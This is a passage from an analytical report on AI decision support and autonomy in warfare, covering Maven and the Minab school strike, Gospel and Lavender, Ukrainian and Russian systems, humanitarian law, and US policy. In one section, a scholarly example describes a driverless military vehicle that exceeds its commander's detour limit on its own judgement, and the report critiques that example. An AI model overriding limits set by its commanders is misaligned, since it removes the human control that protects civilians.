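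5. With Maven's help, the staff did in minutes much of the work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site.

CNN's sources describe the fourth step differently. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, they said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that personnel ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". In the account from Bloomberg's sources, staff trusted the software too much, counting on it to give this kind of warning. If the alerts were part of Maven, staff did have such a warning. If they were in another program, both accounts could be true.

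Other officials told The New York Times in March that the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former officials who blame people and outdated data. It adds that reviewers who had only the old information, and no comparison of old and new images, would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

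These accounts agree that the record was out of date but differ on whether reliance on Maven made anyone less likely to notice. If the reviewers saw only the database entry, studying it for another hour might not have revealed the error. They would have needed the analyst's note, a current image or someone whose job was to look for civilians. Similarly, the major could not have found the patrol's report of fresh digging by rereading the program's recommendation.

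Both sides can accept that a person made the final decision, because a person can approve a target and still depend entirely on what the software and the database supply. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the decision at Minab, and Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human process.

More automation might help with this kind of error. Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Some targeting experts also want targets checked automatically against public maps, which could have helped in Minab, where the school operated openly. But staff may assume that the new checks catch every error, as some reportedly assumed about Maven.

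### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's armed forces described the May 2021 fighting in Gaza as "the first AI war". Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that this meant AI in decision support, not in weapons. In the war that began in October 2023, the two systems that attracted the most attention were Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which proposes people. Arab News reports that these systems and related tools search surveillance feeds, communications data and existing databases, and can recommend munitions and strike schedules. Analysts who had produced about 50 targets a year reportedly began producing as many as 100 a day.

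The main dispute is about what happened after Lavender marked someone. In April 2024 the Israeli +972 Magazine quoted anonymous intelligence officers, one of whom said he spent about 20 seconds on each person marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

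The two sides may be using "identify" differently, since a program that ranks people and leaves the final label to an analyst could fit both descriptions. Records of when each officer opened and approved a file would largely settle the dispute about review times, but the army has not published any. The officers' accounts are first-hand, but they cannot show how common such short reviews were.

Thirteen officers working eight hours a day could spend about an hour on each of a hundred daily proposals, so that volume would not force them to hurry. Lavender listed as many as 37,000 names, according to +972, and at an hour each the same officers would need almost a year to review them. An army that wants to use such a list within weeks needs many more reviewers or must accept shallow checks.

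### Delta and Avengers

Delta, a command-and-control platform that Ukraine's defence ministry developed with NATO partners, gives commanders maps and up-to-date information about the battlefield. An AI program within Delta, called Avengers, analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Avengers does not fire weapons, and people still validate the targets, decide which ones are worth scarce munitions, and manage the risk of escalation.

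By the same calculation as for the brigade's two officers, one continuously staffed post checking 12,000 items a week would have about 50 seconds for each. With 20 such posts, each item would get almost 17 minutes. Ukraine has not published how many people do the checking.

The figure of 12,000 is also a maximum, and many of the items may never become targets. Adding a parked truck to a map needs less care than firing at it. The Cipher Brief raises the concern that exhausted analysts will "rubber-stamp" items they cannot properly re-examine, but it gives no measurements of how Ukrainian staffs review them.

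Yuriy Myronenko, a former deputy defence minister, told the BBC that AI analysed more than 50,000 front-line video streams a month, as Arab News reports. Without Avengers, much of this footage might go unwatched, and some enemy vehicles would go unnoticed. This makes filtering by machine easy to justify, even if the approvals that follow need more people.

Ukraine's forces also use simpler tools. Kropyva, which volunteers developed in 2014, does artillery calculations and sends a target's coordinates to the nearest battery. Between 90% and 95% of Ukrainian gunners reportedly use it. Griselda, an AI system that processes intelligence from drones, satellites and social media, takes 28 seconds to deliver a new item of information, according to a Ukrainian minister. Palantir's chief executive has claimed that his company's software is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine", but he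 has an interest in saying so. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot tell whether such tools contain any AI.

### Jamming and the last part of the flight

Radio jamming gives both sides a reason to move some functions into the drone. The pilot of a remotely flown drone watches its video and steers it over a radio link, so if the enemy jams the link on the final approach, the drone is likely to miss. Designers can avoid this by having the drone follow the target by itself after the pilot has selected it. The Cipher Brief reports that most Ukrainian systems still have an operator in or on the loop, and that they use autonomy for the final approach, navigation through jamming and avoiding collisions, not for choosing targets independently.

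In principle this automates only the last decision stage, carrying out an action a person has selected. However, once the link fails, the pilot can no longer call off the attack, even if a civilian car stops beside the target ten seconds later. The drone could also lose sight of the chosen vehicle behind a building and then lock on to a similar one.

The designers of Ukraine's Octopus interceptor intended it to detect and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief defends this on the grounds that attacks by large numbers of drones leave too little time, so waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised machine fire under rules set in advance. Ukrainian interceptor drones of all kinds destroyed more than 33,000 Russian drones in March 2026, or over 1,000 a day, according to Ukrinform's *Integration of modern military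 command and control systems and AI agents urgent* (2026). The number of these interceptions made without individual approval is not public. Because the target is a machine, a mistaken interception is less likely to kill someone than a mistaken strike on a building, although debris can still fall on people.

Danger to the operators adds to the pressure. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and the defence minister wants to move operators away from the battlefield.

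### One system for Ukraine, smaller tools for Russia

Brigadier General Andrii Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, said in 2026 that staff at command posts from battalion to corps and above were still assessing both sides' numbers, training, logistics and weapons by hand. He wants AI agents to produce this analysis within minutes, simulate how a battle might develop, and recommend decisions to commanders.

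Ukraine's longer-term plan is a single system that makes recommendations at every level, from front-line units to strategic command. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, described it in a Reuters interview carried by The Jerusalem Post. He said that Ukraine keeps a human in the loop for combat decisions, but that AI could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow decisions.

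Russia also spent two decades trying to connect sensors, commanders and weapons in one automated system. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the effort to the early 2000s. The defence ministry wrote technical standards and adopted a Russian operating system. A tactical version reached production by 2018, but field reports described unreliable data links, poor integration between units and little resistance to jamming. CSIS attributes the wider difficulties more to organisation than to technology, citing late and incomplete data and research institutes better suited to building missiles than software.

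Under the pressure of the war, Russia turned to narrower tools. One of them, Glaz/Groza, connects drone crews to artillery:

1. A drone operator finds a target and marks it on the screen.
2. Glaz extracts the coordinates and sends them to a second crew member.
3. Groza calculates the range, direction and elevation from stored firing tables.
4. An officer sends these to the guns, and the crew fires.
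5. The operator marks where the shell landed, and Groza calculates a correction.

CSIS reports that this has cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes. People still find the target and decide to fire. The software mainly replaces spoken reports and manual calculation, so a headquarters can become much faster without any AI that recommends targets.

Russia announced a broader tactical system, Svod, in August 2025, and planned to begin field trials that autumn. Russian military writers assign AI to recognising objects and forecasting the course of a battle, and leave the decision to the commander. Russian specialists consider their image and signal analysis fairly mature, but their text-reading software is at an early stage, which limits automation of the documents and orders that a higher staff handles. CSIS bases its account on military journals, official statements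 and more than 150 Telegram channels, so it covers what Russia intends and what developers discuss better than how units use the software in combat.

Bylina, a Russian electronic warfare system, may give people a smaller role. Nadibaidze and colleagues write that it can reportedly determine how best to jam enemy radars and radios without necessarily involving an operator. Some of the claims about it come from state-controlled media.

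### How far automation reaches

The table leaves out tools for which the public evidence is especially thin.

| Case | Gathering and analysing information | Selecting an action | Carrying it out | Main gap or dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven in the Iran war | Software combines the data and displays possible targets | Software ranks targets and drafts plans, and people choose | People order the strikes | Whether staff relied on it too heavily at Minab |
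| Gospel and Lavender | Software searches the data | Software proposes targets, and people approve them | People order the strikes | How long approval took, and what the software does |
| Avengers within Delta | Software finds enemy assets in video | People validate targets and allocate munitions | People order the strikes | How many people check the results |
| Octopus | The drone detects incoming drones | The drone selects under rules that people set | The drone destroys its target | How often it acts without individual approval |
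| Glaz/Groza | A drone operator finds the target, and software locates it | People decide to fire | Software calculates the aim, and people fire | How units use it in practice |

Armed forces have automated analysis far more than target selection. Every system in the table except Octopus leaves the choice of target to people, at least formally. But Maven, Gospel and Lavender propose targets, and an officer with hundreds of proposals and little time may simply confirm them, making approval a formality without any change in the rules.

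How often this happens is unknown. The longest lists and the shortest reported reviews suggest it is a real danger. The calculation for Avengers shows only how much time would be available at an assumed level of staffing. To measure how often it happens, an armed force would need to compare a sample of its officers' approvals with what was actually at the targets.

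## Which decisions law and ethics keep for people

The law of armed conflict gives people duties, some of which require judgement. It does not list the decisions that a person must make, because states wrote most of it before software could propose a target. How far a commander may automate an attack depends largely on whether people can fulfil their duties through a machine or before it acts.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

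The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but they accept many of its rules as custom that binds every state. Three of its duties bear directly on automated decisions:

- Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage at the time.
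- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing methods that spare civilians, and cancelling an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Suppose the brigade traces the drones flying over the main road to a barn next to a family's home. Software can locate the radio signal and estimate that a strike would probably kill two of the family. Whether two deaths are excessive depends on what the strike would achieve. Destroying the drone crew achieves less if the convoy can take the valley road and lose only 40 minutes than if the main road is the only route. If the crew has left for good, a strike may achieve nothing, and the barn is probably a civilian building again.

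*Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports a panel at which Neil Davison, an adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called an algorithm's output a "technical proxy" for a legal judgement. Software that recognises the shape of a tank has not determined that attacking it is lawful at that moment, since the crew may be surrendering. Davison also warned that if a force has been unlawfully treating armed men of a certain age in a certain area as targets, an algorithm trained on its records will learn to do the same.

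The Protocol does not mention levels of automation, so the last column of this table is an inference from the duties.

| Duty | What software can contribute | What it leaves open | Consequence for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Recognises a tank or locates a signal | Whether the crew is surrendering, or still uses the barn | Approval mode is enough only if the officer can check |
| Proportionality | Estimates civilian deaths | Whether they are excessive for this advantage | Decision support, unless people have already judged a narrow class of attacks |
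| Verifying the target | Compares sources and flags old reports | Whether another look is feasible | The process must leave time for one |
| Cancelling the attack | Detects a change at the target | Whether the change makes the attack unlawful | Somebody can stop it, or it is over before much can change |

Veto mode is poorly suited to these duties when civilians may be present. If the officer is busy, the strike goes ahead without anyone having weighed the harm.

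### The reasonable commander

The law judges a commander by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information then available, not by the result. In 1948 a tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him, but the judges found that he could honestly have thought so. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. States have adopted similar language. Algeria, for example, declared that the circumstances, means and information available at the time are decisive in judging any decision, according to a treaty database kept by WIPO, a UN agency.

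A machine's recommendation is part of that information, but the commander must still use it reasonably. The ICRC argues in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a commentary published with a 2024 report by Arthur Holland Michel, that relying solely on one system's output to decide whether a target is lawful is unlikely to be enough. Commanders must assess information from all available sources, so refusing to consult a tool known to find civilians that people miss could also be unreasonable.

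A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes how hard this could be to apply. In its example, a commander receives a target recommendation from an ally's model, with a confidence of 0.94, and has 90 seconds to authorise the strike. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. According to the article, published Australian doctrine does not settle how the three duties apply to such a recommendation, so the commander has to invent a procedure.

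The confidence score does not settle whether the attack is lawful either, because it presumably measures the reliability of the model's identification and not the risk to nearby civilians. The Cove proposes five questions for the legal officer, beginning with whether the unit's own checks, independent of the AI, show a lawful target. A 30-second review would leave six seconds for each question. Whether such a short review is lawful depends partly on the reason for the rush. If the target is about to fire, a longer check may not be feasible. But if the only reason is that a headquarters chose a fast process, the commander would have a weak case for calling a longer check infeasible.

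According to press accounts of the Minab school strike, an analyst's note about the site never reached the targeting database. If that is right, a court would have to decide whether finding the note was feasible for the people who approved the target, or for those who had left it in a separate system.

### Who answers for the result

Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol set out command responsibility. Commanders must prevent and punish breaches by people under their control. They can be responsible for a subordinate's crime if they had information that should have warned them of it and did not take all feasible measures to stop it.

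This doctrine assumes a subordinate who can commit a crime, which a program cannot do. If an officer approves a wrong target by honest mistake, the superior may have had no crime to prevent, because the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. The state may still owe compensation. But civilians could die through a series of small failures by designers, data clerks and officers, none serious enough to convict anyone.

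Some writers call this a responsibility gap and conclude that machines should not make such decisions. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a chapter on military robots, reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to a system's deployment, so somebody is always responsible. The ICRC agrees that responsibility stays with individuals and their commanders, but adds that decision support may make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce. The chain therefore answers only part of the objection, because investigators can use it to find the people involved, but a court must also establish what each of them knew.

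Requiring a human signature can make accountability worse if the person who signs had no real chance to judge the decision. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands a dangerous situation to its driver, who then takes the blame for the designers' faults. Hawley objected on similar grounds to the reprimand proposed for the Patriot tactical director. An army that wants somebody to answer for a strike has to give that person enough time and information to judge it, and the authority to refuse.

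### Article 36 and software that only advises

Article 36 requires a state that develops or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Missiles plainly need such a review, but it is less clear whether a program that only ranks targets needs one.

Klaudia Klonowska, a legal researcher on the panel that Woodcock reports, distinguishes systems that can link data processing directly to the use of force from systems whose advice takes effect only if a person acts on it. That distinction is a reason to treat target-ranking software as something other than a weapon. However, Article 36 also covers means and methods of warfare, and software that changes how a force chooses whom to attack is arguably part of its method. If a program put a barn on the target list, a review of the missile alone would miss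 the component most likely to cause an unlawful strike.

A very broad reading would be impractical, since weather forecasts and spreadsheets also influence attacks. A workable reading might cover only systems whose output is used directly in one of the legal judgements, such as whether an object is a military objective or how many civilians an attack would harm. This would exclude the convoy program while it only plans routes, but not once somebody uses it to nominate targets.

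The Cove describes an open debate about whether advisory software needs another review when its developers update, retrain or replace the underlying model, and urges Australia to publish a trigger for such reviews. A fixed list of triggers, such as a new model, a new type of target or a new region, would be easier to follow than a rule requiring a review after every small change. Even a thorough review would establish only that the software can be used lawfully, and tired staff may still use it unlawfully.

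### The Red Cross position

The ICRC accepts that decision-support software may help armies analyse more information and protect civilians, but it maintains that people must make the legal determinations. It is most cautious about tools that predict events or recommend actions. Users must be able to understand and challenge the output, check it against another source, and disregard it.

One concern is that software can merge many steps into one. Different people may once have identified a vehicle, estimated the damage, and chosen the weapon, with a chance to object at each step. If one program does all this, the officer's only remaining decision may be whether to trust it. The ICRC calls the resulting approval a "rubber stamp". The more steps the program combines, the more the officer would need to know to make that decision well.

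The organisation also wants armies to preserve time for deliberation, and notes that military trainers already recognise "tactical patience", or slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. Davison asks whether the law in effect sets a speed limit on decisions. The duty to verify a target implies some minimum time, which would vary with the target and the danger of waiting, but the treaties do not specify a figure.

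JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the head of the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General want a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. On decision support, the ICRC submitted 16 preliminary recommendations in April 2025, according to its *AI in Military Decision Making*. The ICRC's interpretation of the law is influential but does not bind states. Additional Protocol I addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Its drafters surely assumed these would be people, but the Protocol does not specify how long before an attack they must decide.

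### Value judgements

Judging proportionality means weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit. Software can estimate that a strike will kill two civilians and delay the enemy by six hours, but no measurement shows whether the delay is worth two lives. At the 2023 panel, Jurriaan van Diggelen of the Dutch research organisation TNO said that a system could calculate safety or mission effectiveness, but people should make the trade-off between them.

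Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a dilemma from Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether families are inside. The American troops can destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. Each choice puts a different group at risk. Better estimates would reduce the uncertainty, but someone would still have to decide how much danger soldiers should accept to protect strangers.

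One objection to the value judgement argument is that people could set the values in advance and let a machine apply them. A commander might forbid any automated attack expected to harm even one civilian, so the machine would not need to weigh lives. The argument is therefore strongest against letting software decide how many civilian deaths a target justifies, and weaker against letting it apply a strict limit set by people. A more permissive limit, such as "up to three civilians for a command post", is harder to defend because the military value of a particular command post changes during the battle.

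### Human dignity

The dignity argument holds that a decision to kill someone should come from a being that can understand what a life is and can hold back, however few mistakes machines make. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2025) stresses the need for human emotion and judgement in the use of force and warns of "digital dehumanisation". In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, makes the related point that a computer compares pixels with statistical patterns and does not see a child or a broom.

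Critics can answer that a shell does not consider its victim either, but this comparison is weak because a gunner has decided to fire the shell at something. Their stronger point is that an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds hardly considers the person. If dignity requires real consideration, a rule that only requires a person to click "approve" does not protect it.

It is also unclear how many additional deaths the dignity principle could justify. Suppose a machine would wrongly kill 10 people where human crews would wrongly kill 20. People who defend using human crews on grounds of dignity have to explain to the families of the 10 additional victims why the way the decision was made mattered more. Some would reply that people have a right not to die by an algorithm's choice, whatever the totals. Better test data would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about ethics. The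 dignity argument does not apply to a machine that shoots down an uncrewed drone, unless debris or a misidentification puts people in danger.

### Meaningful human control

These concerns meet in the demand for meaningful human control, which holds that people must understand, direct and answer for what a system does. Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, traces the phrase to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty provision. Early advocates did not define the phrase in detail. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions:

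- Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances.
- Tracing means that its conduct leads back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it.

The major wants to keep the drivers alive, so the convoy program tracks the major's reasons if it changes its recommendation when a patrol finds signs of mines, but not if it responds only to travel time. The tracing condition is met if the major knows what the program leaves out and accepts the consequences of using it, so a signature from someone who never learned its limits would not be enough.

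Patriot failed both the tracking and the tracing conditions in 2003. The criteria that the Tornado met did not track their purpose, which was to protect the battery from actual missiles. The person who gave the order that led to the loss of the F/A-18 did not have the system's mode in mind, so having a person in the chain was not enough to meet the tracing condition.

Klonowska doubts that "control" is the right word for decision support. The word implies that a person judges independently of the machine and stands above it, but in practice nobody can fully separate the person's influence on a decision from the machine's. It also implies that a person either has control or doesn't, although an officer with five hours to use a system is in a very different position from one with only an hour.

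Van Diggelen and colleagues offer a more practical rule, under which people make all the moral decisions and machines may carry out decisions people have already made. A guided torpedo does this when it follows a ship chosen by the crew that fired it. A mine that waits for a certain engine sound has a looser instruction, and an uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has a looser one still. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that experts will have to judge where carrying out a decision ends and making one begins. Deciding early leaves more time for moral thought but less knowledge of the situation, so they recommend that people decide as much as possible beforehand and adjust those decisions at the last minute.

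### Limits as an extension of the user's will

People also make bad decisions. In August 2009 Ramos was 20 hours into a firefight in Afghanistan when intercepted radio messages, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised fire, his men fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped. A rule-based program also does not tire, and it always gives the same output for the same input. This is useful when the rule is right, but a wrong rule will produce the same error each time it is applied.

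Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, though he allows that autonomous weapons may work in open ocean or orderly airspace. Wood goes further and argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon that nobody supervises after launch. The argument, first published online in 2025, runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine executes a process and does not choose anything.
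2. Its user can restrict the process through the weapon's hardware, the area, the time, and the conditions for identifying a target.
3. A competent user can then reasonably foresee the range of results.
4. The weapon therefore extends the user's will, and the user is responsible for deploying it.

In Wood's example, an anti-tank weapon uses radar, sound and ground vibration to find heavy vehicles with powerful engines. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users might keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it only at night when farmers are at home. If it still hits a bulldozer, they will have taken a known risk, much as a soldier does when throwing a grenade into a building that might contain civilians. On this account, the control that matters is over the rules the weapon follows, not over each shot.

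Wood denies that control requires tracking. His thermostat keeps his office at the temperature he sets, but it cannot detect that a colleague with a medical condition is coming and needs a warmer room. If the colleague falls ill, Wood has been forgetful, but he controlled the thermostat throughout. The example supports his narrow point about control, but it also shows that a user can be fully in control and still harm someone through lack of foresight. Wood accepts this and does not claim that control makes such weapons permissible.

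The comparison with a grenade is less convincing because a grenade explodes within seconds. When a weapon searches for an hour, civilians have much more time to enter the area, and if they do, nobody can fulfil the duty to cancel the attack. Wood answers that longer delays and distances call for stronger precautions. He also assumes that users act in good faith and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. Limits set in advance can still be wrong, as those set by Patriot's designers were.

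Wood calls decision support the typical "will-offloading" technology, because the program makes its suggestion first and the person tends to defer to it. If so, a program at level 4 could leave a person with less control than a weapon at level 10 whose user thought hard about its limits. This is a useful warning against ranking systems by level alone, but it depends on people deferring to software, and officers in the Israeli experiments distrusted it. The two technologies can also be used together. If a staff accepts a program's suggestion about where to send the anti-tank weapon, the weapon extends a decision that the staff has already offloaded.

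### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". Devitt introduced the phrase for authorisation given in advance, but Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command. A commander gives a machine an intent and limits, and the machine works out the rest. They argue that constant supervision fails when an enemy jams the radio link, and that it loses the speed that armies buy autonomous systems for. Armies already assign responsibility through command, so accountability would rest on the unit's training, testing and procedures as well as on one operator's ability to intervene.

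In their invented example, a driverless vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander chooses the partly covered one, putting concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must refer any deviation that adds more than 5% to the journey back to the commander, with a recommendation. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without approval, which the commander gives partway through.

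Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, which armies want in a good subordinate. Most people would agree in the case of a casualty evacuation. But the vehicle exceeded a limit because it calculated that the commander's deeper purpose required it. If a weapon crossed a boundary around a village for the same reason, it would defeat the point of the boundary. The model therefore needs to distinguish limits that a machine may relax to serve the commander's intent from limits that it may never relax, which would include those that protect civilians.

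Mission command also relies on mutual trust, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot trust its commander in return. A commander can have confidence in a machine's tested behaviour, but that confidence does not replace a subordinate's conscience.

### Planning, targeting, escalation and nuclear use

The arguments do not apply with equal force to every military decision.

| Decision | Value judgement | Someone to answer | Dignity | Limits set in advance |
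|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a convoy | Moderate, in weighing speed against lives | Easy to satisfy if an officer has time to review the plan | Mostly indirect | Work well, because people can correct the plan |
| Striking a building with people inside | Strong | Strong, and hard to satisfy with a quick approval | Strong | Work only for narrow cases and short periods |
| Answering a border clash | Strong, and partly political | Strong, up to heads of government | Indirect | Work poorly, because the enemy reacts |
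| Launching nuclear weapons | Extreme | Extreme, though few might be left to hold anyone to account | Extreme | Nobody can test them against a real case |

The arguments give stronger support for showing commanders how planning software weighs lives against time than for keeping software out of planning. Targeting needs finer distinctions, because firing at an incoming missile raises different questions from firing at a family home, even if the same battery could do both.

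Escalation has less to do with the three duties than with politics and the law on when states may use force. The ICRC notes that faster decisions matter here too, because leaders can avoid or escalate a conflict depending on how they respond to a machine's analysis. Suppose two states each use a program that keeps its own forces one alert level above the other's. Both are at level 1 when a false report puts state B at level 2. State A's program moves to 3, B's responds with 4, and A's goes to 5. Each program has done exactly what its owner wanted, within limits that looked prudent on their own. Wood's argument does not cover this well, because the result depends on the other state's program. Officers applying the same rule would do no better, but an officer allowed to pause could call the other side before raising the alert level.

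Nuclear use is the strongest case for reserving a decision for people. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alarm. One success does not prove that officers are reliable, but a human check can still reduce the risk of a mistaken launch. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm once in 10 years and officers catch 99% of these. A mistaken launch would then follow about once in 1,000 years, compared with once in 10 if launch were automatic. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody could measure the real ones without many more such alarms.

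The main argument for automating retaliation is that an enemy could no longer hope to prevent it by killing a country's leaders first. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose, though by most accounts officers in a bunker must take the final step. Retaliation cannot save people already killed, so its value lies almost entirely in deterring the attack. A state can also pursue deterrence with submarines that survive a first strike, with crews who wait for a human order.

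Reserving the launch order for a leader does little if software has shaped everything the leader sees. A president with six minutes to decide and a screen showing an attack with 99% confidence is in much the same position as the officer at 02:47, and cannot send a patrol to look. Warnings from independent kinds of sensor would give the president a way to check the report, and forces that can survive an attack would give more time to do so.

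## What states and alliances have adopted

Governments have written more rules for autonomous weapons than for the software that advises commanders. Most of these rules are policies, which the government or alliance that adopted them can change. They usually call for human judgement or control in general terms, and few require a person to approve each attack.

### The Pentagon's directive

The US Defense Department first issued Directive 3000.09, which defines the three categories of weapon described earlier, in 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, also requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

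The directive does not define "appropriate". A 2016 US statement to the United Nations (UN), cited by Just Security, described the vagueness as deliberate because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. An operator who approves every shot could meet the standard, and so could a commander who sets limits on a weapon and then lets it choose its own targets. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the paper on the aircraft-identification experiments, was the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 update. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

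In 2026 a Pentagon official said that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive's 2023 text does not require an operator in the loop, and it sets out how senior officials may approve a fully autonomous weapon.

Most of the directive's requirements apply before a weapon reaches a unit. Testers must show that it works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must show what the weapon is doing and give trained operators a clear way to switch functions on and off. The Department of Defense also requires the armed services to review each weapon's legality and certify that its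 operators are trained to exercise judgement. Commanders in the field may use the weapon only in ways consistent with its testing and approval.

Several of these rules address the kinds of failure that killed three allied airmen in 2003. Clearer feedback might have reminded the Patriot tactical director that his batteries were in automatic mode, and better training might have led the crews to doubt what they saw on the screen.

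Many autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, once before formal development starts and again before units receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review.

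Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if their targets are objects and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming them

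The second exemption would probably cover a new air defence system that worked like Patriot. The exemption is reasonable because such weapons protect people from attacks that leave no time for approval. But the losses of 2003 show that a supervised, defensive weapon can still kill friendly aircrew. An exempt weapon must still pass the ordinary tests and legal reviews, so its safety depends heavily on whether the people who run them pass on what they learn, which did not happen with Patriot.

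### Software that does not count as a weapon

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon. It therefore does not cover the brigade's convoy program or, on an ordinary reading, Maven when it ranks targets for a staff to choose from. The directive does not require anyone to approve a new model that proposes a thousand targets a day, although a new autonomous drone may need approval from three senior officials.

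Such software is still subject to the law of war and to five principles that the Pentagon adopted for its AI in 2020, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. To count as reliable, a system must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within them, which is hard to reconcile with an all-purpose chat assistant. The principles do not name an official who has to confirm that a particular system meets them.

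CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would close part of the gap, though perhaps less than expected, because the enlarged system would probably be semi-autonomous, and so exempt from senior review, if people still chose the targets from Maven's list.

It would become subject to the rules on testing, training and displays, which may matter more than extra signatures for a system like Maven. According to one account of the Minab school strike, some staff expected the software to warn them about outdated intelligence. Under the directive, their training would have had to cover the system's limitations, including whether it gave such warnings.

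### An overdue revision and a new targeting doctrine

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public one. An unpublished revision may exist. The military approved a new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and Bloomberg revealed it in June.

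Before the deadline, senators disagreed about the main danger. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that he feared a rushed change. He said that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Mike Rounds, a Republican, thought any policy might be out of date within six months and wanted it to account for what adversaries were building. Horowitz was less worried about the revision because he trusted the military to put reliability first.

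On 30 September US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which is to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Army intends to speed up the fielding of autonomous fires (artillery and missiles), combat vehicles and other systems by fiscal year 2028, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

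The April doctrine covers how US forces choose their targets, so unlike the directive, it applies to the use of decision support. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future says that humans currently initiate actions and describes a future move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that faster wars and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

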